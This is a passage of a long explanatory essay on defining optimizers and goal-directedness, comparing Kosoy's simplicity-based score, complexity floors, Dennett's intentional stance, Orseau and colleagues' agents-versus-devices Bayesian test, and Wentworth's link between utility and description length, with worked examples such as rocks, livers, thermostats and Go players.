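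A more recent and even broader proposal defines an outcome influencing system as anything that has preferences and uses its capabilities to bring about outcomes that fit them. This includes AI systems, companies and even the bottle cap, though the cap's capability is extremely fragile because it can't screw itself back on. *ball gravity has a downhill preference* applies the idea to a ball together with gravity, and claims that the ball's preference for rolling downhill is technically the same kind of thing as a human preference.

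One advantage of such a broad class is that it includes systems that can be dangerous without being optimizers in any narrow sense, such as the alien drone. It also directs attention to differences between its members. *ball gravity has a downhill preference* asks where the ball's preference for rolling downhill ends and its capability to do so begins, because it would be useful to separate the two in a neural network. The ball seems to have no such boundary, but a robot does, since one can change its goal without changing its skills, which is what retargetability measures.

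But a broad class is useful only if its members can be ranked, and ranking them by robustness puts some in the wrong order. One reader gave the example of a metal bar that is hotter at one end. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution, even if a small piece is cut off. Removing a small piece of the computer that runs an AI system might stop the system, so by this test the bar is more robust than the AI. Flint notices the same problem in his example of the ball and the robot. Adding the robot makes the system more robust in some ways, but it also creates many new ways for a tiny change to make it fail. For example, a single altered bit could make the robot carry the ball uphill.

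Kosoy raises another problem in a review. If AI is dangerous because it optimizes, and optimizing means converging on a target, then pandemics and runaway global warming belong to the same class of risk, although they need very different solutions. The definition is also too broad for Filan's purpose. He wanted to recognise a dangerous program before running it, but a harmless routine for finding square roots is one of the definition's clearest examples of an optimizing system.

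## Requiring a simple goal or a minimum of complexity

Flint was reluctant to replace his target set with a ranking of states, because every system fits some ranking. A definition can avoid this problem by limiting which goals count. A goal constructed to fit a complicated system is usually long, because it has to specify everything the system does, whereas "win at Go" is short. The usual measure is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something. The description length of a goal U is written K(U).

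### Why a limit on goals is an assumption

Rohin Shah's 2018 argument that coherence theorems allow any behaviour is mainly about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries. One lottery might give a 50 per cent chance of tea and a 50 per cent chance of coffee. Shah suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to write down choices briefly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the choices are transitive, so that anyone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the choice in every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the choices also meet the theorem's other conditions, ten numbers determine every choice between lotteries. The theorem allows any ten numbers.

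In a world without chance, the theorem reduces to little more than transitivity. Shah finds it very odd to infer from transitivity alone that an advanced AI would be dangerous. The inference works if we also assume that the AI cares about things, and that those things are probably simple. But Shah points out that this already assumes the goal-directedness that the theorem was supposed to establish.

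Some replies try to get the restriction from elsewhere. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that systems still face pressure to become coherent, because a system with conflicting preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to revise them. This is plausible for a system that already cares about something, but a rock has no preferences to revise. Another reply is that a policy with no pattern is physically impossible to implement, because it would need a table of responses larger than the universe. Shah answers that a robot that twitches at random would be easy to build.

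Vanessa Kosoy accepts Shah's central point but thinks the theorems were meant to work in the other direction, showing that if a system is goal-directed, then maximizing expected utility is the right model for it. Kosoy concludes that researchers need better assumptions about goals, and that simplicity is one candidate. A definition may therefore require simple goals, but its proposer has to defend that requirement on its merits, because it doesn't follow from the theorems.

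### Kosoy's measure

The most obvious rule is to ignore goals longer than some limit, such as 100 bits. This excludes a robot whose twitches replay 1,000 recorded coin flips, because a goal written to fit those twitches takes about 1,000 bits. It doesn't exclude the rock, which does so little that a goal written to fit its behavior is short. The goal therefore has to be short compared with what it takes to achieve it.

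Kosoy developed a measure along these lines, and uses it in PreDCA, a proposed design for a safe AI. The AI would look for agents that could have prevented its creation, pick out the humans among them and pursue their goals. It would therefore need a rule for deciding whether any given program is an agent and what its goal is. In bits, a candidate goal U scores

score(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G\*)] − K(U)

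- G is the program under test, and G\* is the policy it actually follows.
- π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution, ξ.
- U(π) is the average utility if the program follows π instead. The average is over possible worlds, weighted by a prior ζ, which gives each world a probability before any observations.
- Pr[…] is the probability that the random policy does at least as well as G\*.

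The first term is Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel call this term the program's physicalist intelligence, g, and write it with losses, where lower is better. They suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ, which make simple worlds and simple policies more probable. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, the chance that a random policy does as well as the system is roughly 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that does as well. The score is then about n − K(U). A positive score means that achieving the goal this well takes more bits than stating it.

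As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rock's policy of doing nothing takes 5 bits and the goal of staying by the path takes 20. This goal scores 5 − 20 = −15. The made-to-measure goal consists of the policy plus about 10 bits for "1 for following this policy, 0 otherwise", so it scores 5 − 15 = −10. A goal that values every outcome equally takes about 3 bits, and any policy achieves it, so it scores 0 − 3 = −3. This is the highest score of the three, so the calculation treats the rock as having no preferences.

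For a Go player, the goal of winning might take 500 bits to describe, mostly for the rules. Suppose the shortest ordinary program that wins as often as he does takes 900 bits. Winning then scores 900 − 500 = 400. If a full description of his own policy takes 5,000 bits, the made-to-measure goal scores 5,000 − 5,010 = −10, the same as for the rock, because the length of that goal always grows with the length of the policy it describes.

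### Short programs that play perfectly

The rules of Go plus 50 bits for "examine every continuation and pick the best move" make a 550-bit program that plays perfectly. This is now the shortest program that wins as often as the Go player does, so his score drops to 50, and no other player can score higher. The same problem arises whenever a short program could find the best policy by brute force. A comment on *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, raises a similar worry about a related measure of agency, that some very agentic programs might get low scores because explicit optimization algorithms have short descriptions.

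Kosoy addresses this by counting a program's computation as well as its length, for example by adding one bit for each doubling of the running time. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, which is about 2⁵⁶⁵, so examining them all adds at least 565 bits. The brute-force program's total is then at least 1,115 bits. If the ordinary program's 900 bits already include its running time, it has the lowest total again, and the player's score returns to 400.

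Kosoy's version can penalize five resources separately: description length, running time, memory, and the time and memory spent on preparation, such as training. The judge has to set the size of each penalty as part of the frame. Kosoy later found that the measure can also work without a penalty for computation. If the system has to do well across all the worlds that a program could simulate, weighted by simplicity, no program can compute the best policy, even by brute force. For a single known game like Go, the computation penalty is still necessary.

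### Finding the program in the world

The formula assumes that we know which program to test. Kosoy and Appel ask which programs the universe is running, rather than drawing a boundary around a lump of matter. Their answer depends on whether physical events vary with a program's output. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1, and a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

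This approach reduces the judge's freedom to draw boundaries, but it also limits which goals a program can have. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, running more computations in the universe can never increase an agent's loss. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then rank death as the worst possible outcome, so it cannot prefer death to torture. Kosoy considers this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, though according to a later addition to the text, there seem to be interesting ways to avoid it.

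### A floor for the system itself

A definition can also require the system to have some minimum complexity, whatever its goal. The naive definition counts anything that reliably brings about some state as an optimizer. Suppose we also require a complexity of at least 4,000 bits. This minimum has to apply to the system's policy rather than its physical description, because a list of the positions of all the atoms in a rock would be far longer than any Go program.

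The rock and the bottle cap now fail, since doing nothing takes only a few bits to describe. The liver passes easily, because no short rule covers how it adjusts its handling of a great many substances to what its owner eats and drinks. But the minimum doesn't restrict which goal we attribute to the liver, so we can still say that it optimizes its owner's bank balance.

The floor also excludes real optimizers. Gradient descent, the method in Flint's square-root program, fits in ten lines of code with 40 characters each, which take up 3,200 bits at 8 bits a character and less after compression. Yet a device that replays 10,000 recorded coin flips passes, because random sequences have the longest descriptions.

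Lowering the minimum complexity enough to include gradient descent would also admit many other short programs. The exact minimum hardly matters for Filan's purpose, because large neural networks have so many parameters that practically all of them would meet it, including those that don't optimize for anything.

### A floor on how a system handles information

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* uses three classes of system to set a strict standard of adaptation, which is also a minimum requirement for agency. It holds that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are. In the formulas, I is the input, R is the response, t is time and ε is random noise.

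- In Class I, R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, and it has no memory. Examples include ordinary resistors and simple reflexes.
- In Class II, R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which may involve a memory of earlier inputs. One example is a filter that smooths an electrical signal.
- In Class III, Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = 𝒢(Tₜ, Rₜ). The rule itself now changes after each response, in a way given by 𝒢. The examples include biological neural networks.

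The paper illustrates the classes by simulating a thermostatic switch and two memristors, one ideal and one adaptive. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The ideal memristor follows a fixed rule, while the adaptive one also adjusts its sensitivity and baseline to its recent activity.

| Test | Switch (Class I) | Ideal memristor (Class II) | Adaptive memristor (Class III) |
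|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against a wave-shaped input | Two fixed lines | A loop that repeats | A loop that gradually shifts |
| Sensitivity as the input speeds up | Constant | Settles at a constant level | Rises |
| Delay when the input changes sign | None | Small and constant | Grows steadily |

A loop in the first test indicates memory, because the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before. In the second test, the input's frequency rises from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second. The researchers fit a straight line to the input and output in a window of about 4 seconds, then move the window forward 1 second and repeat. The slope of each line is the sensitivity. An adaptive system's slope changes over the run, and in the simulation it rises clearly after 30 to 40 seconds. The researchers don't try to quantify adaptivity precisely or set a threshold for how much change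 puts a system in Class III.

The simulated switch is a poor model of a thermostat. It turns on and off at regular intervals whatever its input, so it couldn't control the temperature of a room. The paper also puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are much the same device, in Class II. Class II fits better, because you should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise, and "heater on" doesn't reveal whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17.

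The line between Class II and Class III is less firm than the formulas suggest. The system carries Tₜ from one moment to the next, so we can treat Tₜ as part of its memory. The rule 𝒢 for updating that memory never changes, so the same system is then in Class II. A system's class therefore depends on what the observer counts as its rule and what as its memory. This is a choice of frame, although the paper criticizes Abel and colleagues for making agency depend on one.

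As a filter for optimizers, the requirement has much the same faults as a lower limit on description length. The liver plausibly passes, since regular drinking makes it produce more of an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. Gradient descent with a fixed step size fails because its estimate changes but its update rule doesn't. A Go program whose parameters are fixed after training would also fail, as it does under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

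### The choice of language

Description length depends on the programming language. A language could have a 3-bit command for the goal "do exactly what this player does", which took 5,010 bits before. Switching to that language doesn't bring back made-to-measure goals under Kosoy's measure, because it shortens the player's policy as well. A program can name the goal in 3 bits and add about 10 more for "do whatever scores best on it", so the difference between the two lengths stays small.

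More generally, a translator program can convert descriptions from one language to another, so changing the language changes a score by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the system. Kosoy considers this an advantage over an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which can rank even a stupid policy as the most intelligent if the language is badly chosen. But the fixed number may be in the hundreds or thousands. That matters little for a system that scores a million bits, but it could decide whether a thermostat, or the Go player who scores 400, counts as an optimizer.

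The language also matters when two goals have similar scores. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe any policy that keeps a liver's owner as healthy, or as rich, as the actual liver does. If "healthy" takes 60 bits and "rich" takes 80, subtracting these gives scores of 9,940 and 9,920. In PreDCA, each bit counts as a factor of two in probability, so health is about a million times more likely than wealth to be the liver's goal. In a language designed for accountants, "rich" might be shorter than "healthy", and wealth would then be the more likely goal.

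### Mistakes that look like goals

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. In their split of behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, anyone who has both can work out the policy π by applying p to R, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Conversely, adding a few bits to a description of the policy is enough to specify any of the three pairs that fit every deterministic policy, such as the one with a reward of zero. Each of these pairs is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the correct pair for a human is probably more complex than these, because it contains information that the behaviour alone does not.

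Turning any pair of planner and reward into its opposite also adds little complexity, because it takes only one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. The opposite pair can describe a Go player as someone who wants to lose but always picks the worst moves for losing.

Kosoy's measure avoids these readings because it doesn't include a planner. A goal counts only if the system achieves it better than random policies would. Nearly every policy loses at least as often as a strong player does, so the goal of losing scores about −500. But the measure can still count an error as a preference. Suppose the player always falls for one particular trap, which takes 30 bits to describe. The goal "win, but fall for this trap" then takes 530 bits, and the simplest policy that achieves it as well as he does might take 930. Its score is 400, the same as for winning, so simplicity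 gives no reason to call the trap a weakness rather than something he wants.

Kosoy hoped that such ambiguities would disappear for sufficiently intelligent systems. Contrary to Armstrong's view, Kosoy conjectured that if two goals both give a system a high enough score, the best policy for one is also nearly the best for the other. It would then matter little which of the two goals an AI assisting that system chose. Kosoy later thought the formal version of the conjecture was false, though a different version might hold. Neither version would help with the amateur, whose score is modest.

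### An agent with false beliefs

Applied naively, Kosoy's measure assigns the wrong goal to Alice, the deceived painting lover in the reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose her button works only after she solves a puzzle, and the simplest policy that presses it as often as she does takes 200 bits to describe. The goals "create paintings" and "destroy paintings" take 40 bits each. If we calculate utilities from what the button really does, destruction scores 200 − 40 = 160. Creation scores about −40, since even doing nothing would leave more paintings than Alice does.

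An earlier version of Kosoy's measure is a compromise between using one prior for every agent and extracting each agent's own. The judge may attribute any prior to the agent, but the score is reduced by a penalty, in bits, that grows as the prior departs from a standard simplicity prior. Alice's evidence would convince anyone with the standard prior that the button creates paintings, so creation scores 160 with no penalty. To explain her behaviour as an attempt to destroy paintings, the judge must give her a prior that makes her distrust all the evidence she has seen. If the penalty for that prior is 20 bits, destruction scores 140, and creation is about a million times more likely.

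This also handles the Go player who doesn't know that Shin is behind him, since an ordinary prior gives him no reason to expect a stand-in. But it requires the judge to know what evidence the agent has had. An agent with very unusual assumptions would also incur a large penalty for them, and might score low even if it pursued its goal very skillfully.

### Verdicts on the standard cases

The first column uses Kosoy's measure with a penalty for computation. The other two show whether a minimum requirement would exclude the system. The table includes gradient descent because the repairs treat it differently from the Go player.

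| Case | Positive score for a simple goal | Meets a floor of 4,000 bits | In Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Liver | Yes, probably for its owner's health | Yes | Yes |
| Ball in a valley | No | No | No |
| Empty board | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Probably not, as its rule is about as short as its goal | No | No |
| Go player | Yes | Yes | Yes |
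| Ten-line gradient descent | Low at best | No | No |

The ball and the bottle cap fail in the first column because neither has a choice of policies. Even if a judge gives the cap a choice, such as being able to unscrew itself, staying put is still among its simplest policies. This rules out the cap without comparing it with an absent cap, which caused the trouble in Filan's example.

The first column is harder to calculate for a real system. Nobody can compute description length in general, because no procedure can always tell whether a shorter program would do the same job. Finding a short program that matches the system lowers the estimate of its score, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the score is high. Showing that a neural network is not an optimizer would also require checking every simple goal it might have.

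## Comparing a goal-based description with a mechanical one

Even a short goal can describe a system poorly. A rock beside a path could be given the goal "stay by the path", but the mechanical description "lies still unless something moves it" is also short, and it correctly predicts what the rock does after a kick. A definition can therefore compare the best goal-based description of a system with the best mechanical one, and count the system as an optimizer only if the goal-based description predicts its behaviour better.

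### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants.

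The intentional stance works for many things. Dennett applies it to people, chess computers, clams that keep their shells shut while they believe there is danger, and apple trees that blossom once they conclude it is spring. An electrician used it to explain how to protect Dennett's water pump from lightning, which "always wants to find the best way to ground". In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

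Dennett saw that this definition might include everything. Someone could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because the prediction gives us no new information. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and he had chosen the belief and desire to fit.

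With people and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical method. Dennett notes that a typical chess position allows very many legal moves, but only about half a dozen have any merit. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the player always picks one of the 6 sensible ones. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win gives the actual move a probability of 1/6 on average, compared with 1/30 for someone who guesses at random. Over 40 such moves, the observer gives the whole sequence a probability about 10²⁸ times higher than the guesser does.

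*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains how excluding the lectern leads to another objection. If the lectern is excluded because physics predicts it just as well, then people should be excluded for anyone who can predict them by physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could do this, and could calculate the stock market's closing figures days ahead from the movements of particles. Dennett replies that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. But they would miss that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

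The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), and later work on agents and devices takes up this passage. In *True Believers*, he jokingly grants it about half a dozen beliefs, but notes that it has no concept of heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. There would be more reason to attribute beliefs about a room to it if it could see people shivering, work out that it must be cold in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel.

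In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds a useful test, which a system passes if a goal explains a group of its behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers these behaviours and no others. "It wants food" covers them, so the goal-based description adds something to the chemical one. A simple thermostat fails the test because the bending of its metal strip explains everything it does.

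### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the function it optimizes. They first try the idea informally on three examples from Dennett:

- A stone falls along a curve called a parabola. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes this curve and not another, so Newton's laws are the better description.
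- For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.
- For a game-playing computer they choose the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network is purely reactive, since it goes straight from a position to a move, yet it plays well even without AlphaGo's search through possible continuations. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

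The formal version has to allow for an observer who doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one. Each side is therefore a mixture, meaning a weighted average over many candidates. If x stands for the inputs so far and y for the outputs, then

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).

In the device mixture M_d, the term d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce exactly these outputs, and w_d is the weight of that device before any evidence. In the agent mixture M_g, the term π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u, and w_u is the weight of that goal. The weights in each mixture add to 1, so a mixture with more candidates spreads its weight more thinly.

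At each step, each of these agents picks one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know this error rate and averages over all values from 0 to 1. The agent may also be uncertain about its environment and learn about it as it acts.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of 1/2, which cancel out in Bayes' rule:

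P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

### A triangle among balloons

They tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. The agent mixture has only four goals, one for each balloon. The devices in the other mixture respond only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. Six kinds of cell and four directions make 24 situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, possible rules.

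Both mixtures update their probabilities during a run. In a new situation, the device mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has been in the same situation six times and made the same move each time, that move gets 7/10. If the triangle has made ten moves in a row that were among the best for a goal, the other mixture gives a probability of 11/12 that an agent with that goal will make another such move.

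The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and calculated each description's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the description assigned to the triangle's moves. Lower values are better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
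| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 99.9 per cent.

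The detour is even stronger evidence for an agent, with odds of about 98,000 to 1, although the triangle takes nearly twice as long as necessary. The odds are higher because a longer path supplies more evidence and because this balloon is hard to reach by simply reacting to the nearest cell. The method can therefore recognise an agent that often makes mistakes.

The random walk gets a probability of 92 per cent for being a device. However, giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The formula assumes that one of the two descriptions is right, so the 92 per cent shows only that the mechanical description fits better than the goal-based one, even though both fit poorly.

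The verdicts also depend on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues note that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" seems to remove the need to give the wall-following triangle a goal, though an observer may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. Their calculation didn't test "avoid walls" as a goal, because the only goals in it were balloons. "Avoid walls" might have scored badly anyway, since it leaves many moves equally good and so doesn't predict a particular path. But a night watchman whose goal is to check every stretch of wall in turn could take the same path as the triangle, and would then get the same score.

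In another run, the result depends on whether agents are allowed to change their goals. The triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards a different one before it gets there. The device mixture scores 64.49 and agents that keep the same goal throughout score 92.14, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. When Orseau and colleagues allow agents to change their goal with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent score drops to 30.30, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one for an agent. Allowing this is reasonable because people do change their minds, but a judge who didn't think of it would have been extremely confident in the wrong answer.

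*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. In such a world, a computer can work out the best move towards each balloon from every cell. Nobody can do this for every position in Go, so the method can't be applied directly to the policy network that illustrates it.

### The cost of an interpreter

The device mixture in the gridworld is narrow, because its rules use no information from beyond the next cell. Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal prior, which includes every rule that a computer can follow and halves a rule's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. A mixture with this prior predicts well because, if the right rule takes 100 bits to describe, the mixture's total prediction loss is at most 100 bits more than that rule's, however long the observer watches.

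But the computable rules include programs that plan. An interpreter is a program that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Suppose it is c bits long. Adding it to a goal of 500 bits gives a device of 500 + c bits that behaves exactly like the agent. The device mixture therefore contains a copy of every agent, with 2⁻ᶜ times the weight the agent has in its own mixture. It follows that

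M_d ≥ 2⁻ᶜ · M_g,

so the odds for an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1.

The size of this cap depends on the programming language. If "examine every continuation and pick the best move" takes 50 bits, the odds can reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to 1. In a language with a 3-bit command for planning, they can't exceed 8 to 1, so the probability that a Go champion is an agent stays below 90 per cent however many games the observer watches.

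A similar limit applies in the other direction if the goals also have a universal prior. Any deterministic device can be described as an agent with a goal tailored to the device's behavior. This description is only a few bits longer than the device's own, plus a small allowance for mistakes the agent might have made. Each mixture can then imitate the other, so much of the verdict depends on the lengths of two short programs.

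A speed prior weakens the imitation by also penalizing computing time, including the time a device spends planning. But the formula doesn't count the computation the observer uses to work out an agent's best actions for each goal. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. For example, suppose a device's program takes 1,000 bits and its running time adds 40, for a total of 1,040. Describing the device as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does takes only about 1,010 bits, because the formula adds nothing for time.

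As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting each bit of the goal twice, which raises that goal's total to 2,020 bits and makes the device the better description again. Doubling can also exclude real optimizers. Suppose the goal of winning at Go takes 500 bits, and a fast program that makes the same moves as a certain expert comes to 900 bits, including its running time. The goal is the better description by 400 bits, but doubling raises it to 1,000 bits, 100 more than the program. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example, without deriving it, so anyone who uses it has to defend the factor of two as part of the frame.

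### When the source code is known

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan objects to defining an optimizer as something we can usefully predict by assuming it has a goal but not by mechanical means. Anyone who has a program's source code can compute what it will do, so no program would be an optimizer to them. Filan wanted a definition that works in this situation.

The formula of Orseau and colleagues has the same problem if the prior represents what the observer knows. If the observer is certain that a system runs a particular deterministic program, her device mixture contains only that program and assigns the system's actual outputs a probability of 1. No agent mixture can assign them a higher probability, so the probability that the system is an agent is at most 1/2, even if the program beats every human at Go.

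One commenter on Filan's post accepts this consequence and argues that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers. Bubbles in boiling water grow, travel towards lower pressure, split and die, so from the outside they look much like bacteria. The commenter thinks people don't see bubbles as agents because they understand the physics and can make more bubbles at will. Filan replies that he can fully understand and reproduce a program that runs the UCB algorithm, and it still seems to him to optimize. UCB chooses between options with unknown payoffs by picking the one with the highest optimistic estimate. If one slot machine seems to pay 5 ± 1 and another 4 ± 3, UCB plays the second because its optimistic estimate is 7, compared with 6 for the first.

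A defender of Dennett could answer that having a program's code isn't the same as being able to predict what it will do. Someone may understand every line of a chess program that searches many moves ahead and still be unable to work out its next move without running it. The most practical way to predict the move is then to assume it will be a good one. But this answer doesn't cover UCB, whose choices anyone can work out on paper.

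In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers a pattern real if some description is shorter than a full listing of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so the answer doesn't depend on how much the observer can compute. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the picture shows black bars with a few stray dots, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. He adds that giving each picture a name doesn't help, because naming all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures takes names of up to 900 bits.

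By this standard, a pattern in a program's behaviour is still real after someone reads the source code. However, the standard is too easy to meet. "The rock lies by the path all week" is much shorter than an hourly record of the rock's position, and so is "the rock wants to lie by the path". To exclude the rock, a judge has to compare the goal-based description with the best mechanical description instead of the full record. For a program, the source code is then a serious alternative to the goal-based description again. Dennett can easily defend the reality of the pattern, but that doesn't show that the pattern requires a goal.

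Another possible reply is that the two descriptions don't compete. McGregor and colleagues regard a mechanism and a set of goals and beliefs as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. This seems right for AlphaGo's policy network, which is a list of numbers and also plays to win. But if a mechanical description is no reason to reject a goal-based one, it is no reason to reject the rock's goal either. Biehl and Virgo likewise don't compare predictions. They ask only whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and goals, so they can't use Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

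The most promising reply is to fix the prior in advance, so that everyone uses the same language and the same penalty for computing time. Two people who observed the same behaviour would then reach the same verdict, even if only one of them had read the code. The verdict would still depend on the interpreter and the penalties.

Even a fixed prior leaves a gap in arguments about dangerous AI. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Rohin Shah notes that in these arguments, an AI system behaves in a new way once it is deployed because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If being an agent just means being predictable from the intentional stance, we still need to know why the system is predictable in that way. A goal that fitted everything the system did in the laboratory may not fit its behavior elsewhere.

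### Compressing the world instead of the behaviour

Description length also has a quite different connection with goals. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a particular code. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable states and long ones for improbable states. Wentworth constructs a model M that gives higher probabilities to states with higher utility:

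P(X | M) = 2^(αu(X)) / Z.

Here u(X) is the utility of the state X, α is any positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for this model uses −log₂ P(X | M) = log₂ Z − αu(X) bits for the state X, so states with higher utility have shorter descriptions.

Suppose a builder assigns a utility of 2 to a finished house, 1 to bare walls, and 0 to both a heap of bricks and scattered bricks. With α = 1, these states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so describing them takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Turning the heap into a house shortens the description from 3 bits to 1. In effect, the builder is trying to make the world match a model in which there is probably a house.

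*Agents and Devices* is about how well an observer can describe what a system does, rather than how short a description the system's state has in a code based on its goal. These two measures can give different results. When a Go player loses, the goal of winning may describe his moves very well, although the board ends up in a state with a long description in the code based on that goal. A rock by the path is in a state with a very short description if the code is based on the goal of lying there, but that goal adds nothing to the mechanical description of the rock.

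Wentworth's result can't be used to distinguish optimizers from other systems, because it holds for every utility function, including one chosen to fit a particular system. His formal definition of an optimizer requires that the expected number of bits keep falling until it reaches its minimum, and that this happen from many starting points. But as he says, that is roughly Flint's idea of convergence, and it also counts the ball in the valley as an optimizer.

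The number of bits saved doesn't measure optimization either. One commenter imagines a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, where someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Avoiding every hated state achieves everything this person wants, but narrows the possibilities only from 100 bits to about 99.58. In Wentworth's code, the saving is α times the gain in expected utility. If all states were equally likely at the start, the gain is 0.25, so the saving is 0.25 bits with α = 1 and 25 bits with α = 100. The equivalence determines which outcomes are better, but anyone can change the size of the saving by choosing a different α.

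### Verdicts on the standard cases

The table assumes a judge who uses a fixed prior and doesn't have special knowledge of the system's code.

| Case | Goal-based description | Mechanical description | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Stay by the path | Lies still unless moved | Mechanical |
| Bottle cap | Keep the water in | A rigid object of a certain shape | Mechanical |
| Liver | Make its owner rich | A list of its chemical functions | Mechanical, for most judges |
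| Ball in a valley | Reach the bottom | Newton's laws and the shape of the valley | Mechanical |
| Empty board | Stay empty | The rule of the Game of Life | Mechanical |
| Thermostat | Keep to the temperature on the dial | Heat when it is too cold | About equal |
| Go player | Win | The workings of his brain | Goal-based |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Win | A huge list of numbers | Goal-based |

These verdicts mostly match the expected ones. The ball fails because its goal predicts where it will stop but not how it gets there. The stone's parabola counts against a goal for the same reason. The verdict on the liver is less certain because it still depends on what the judge knows about the rest of the body.

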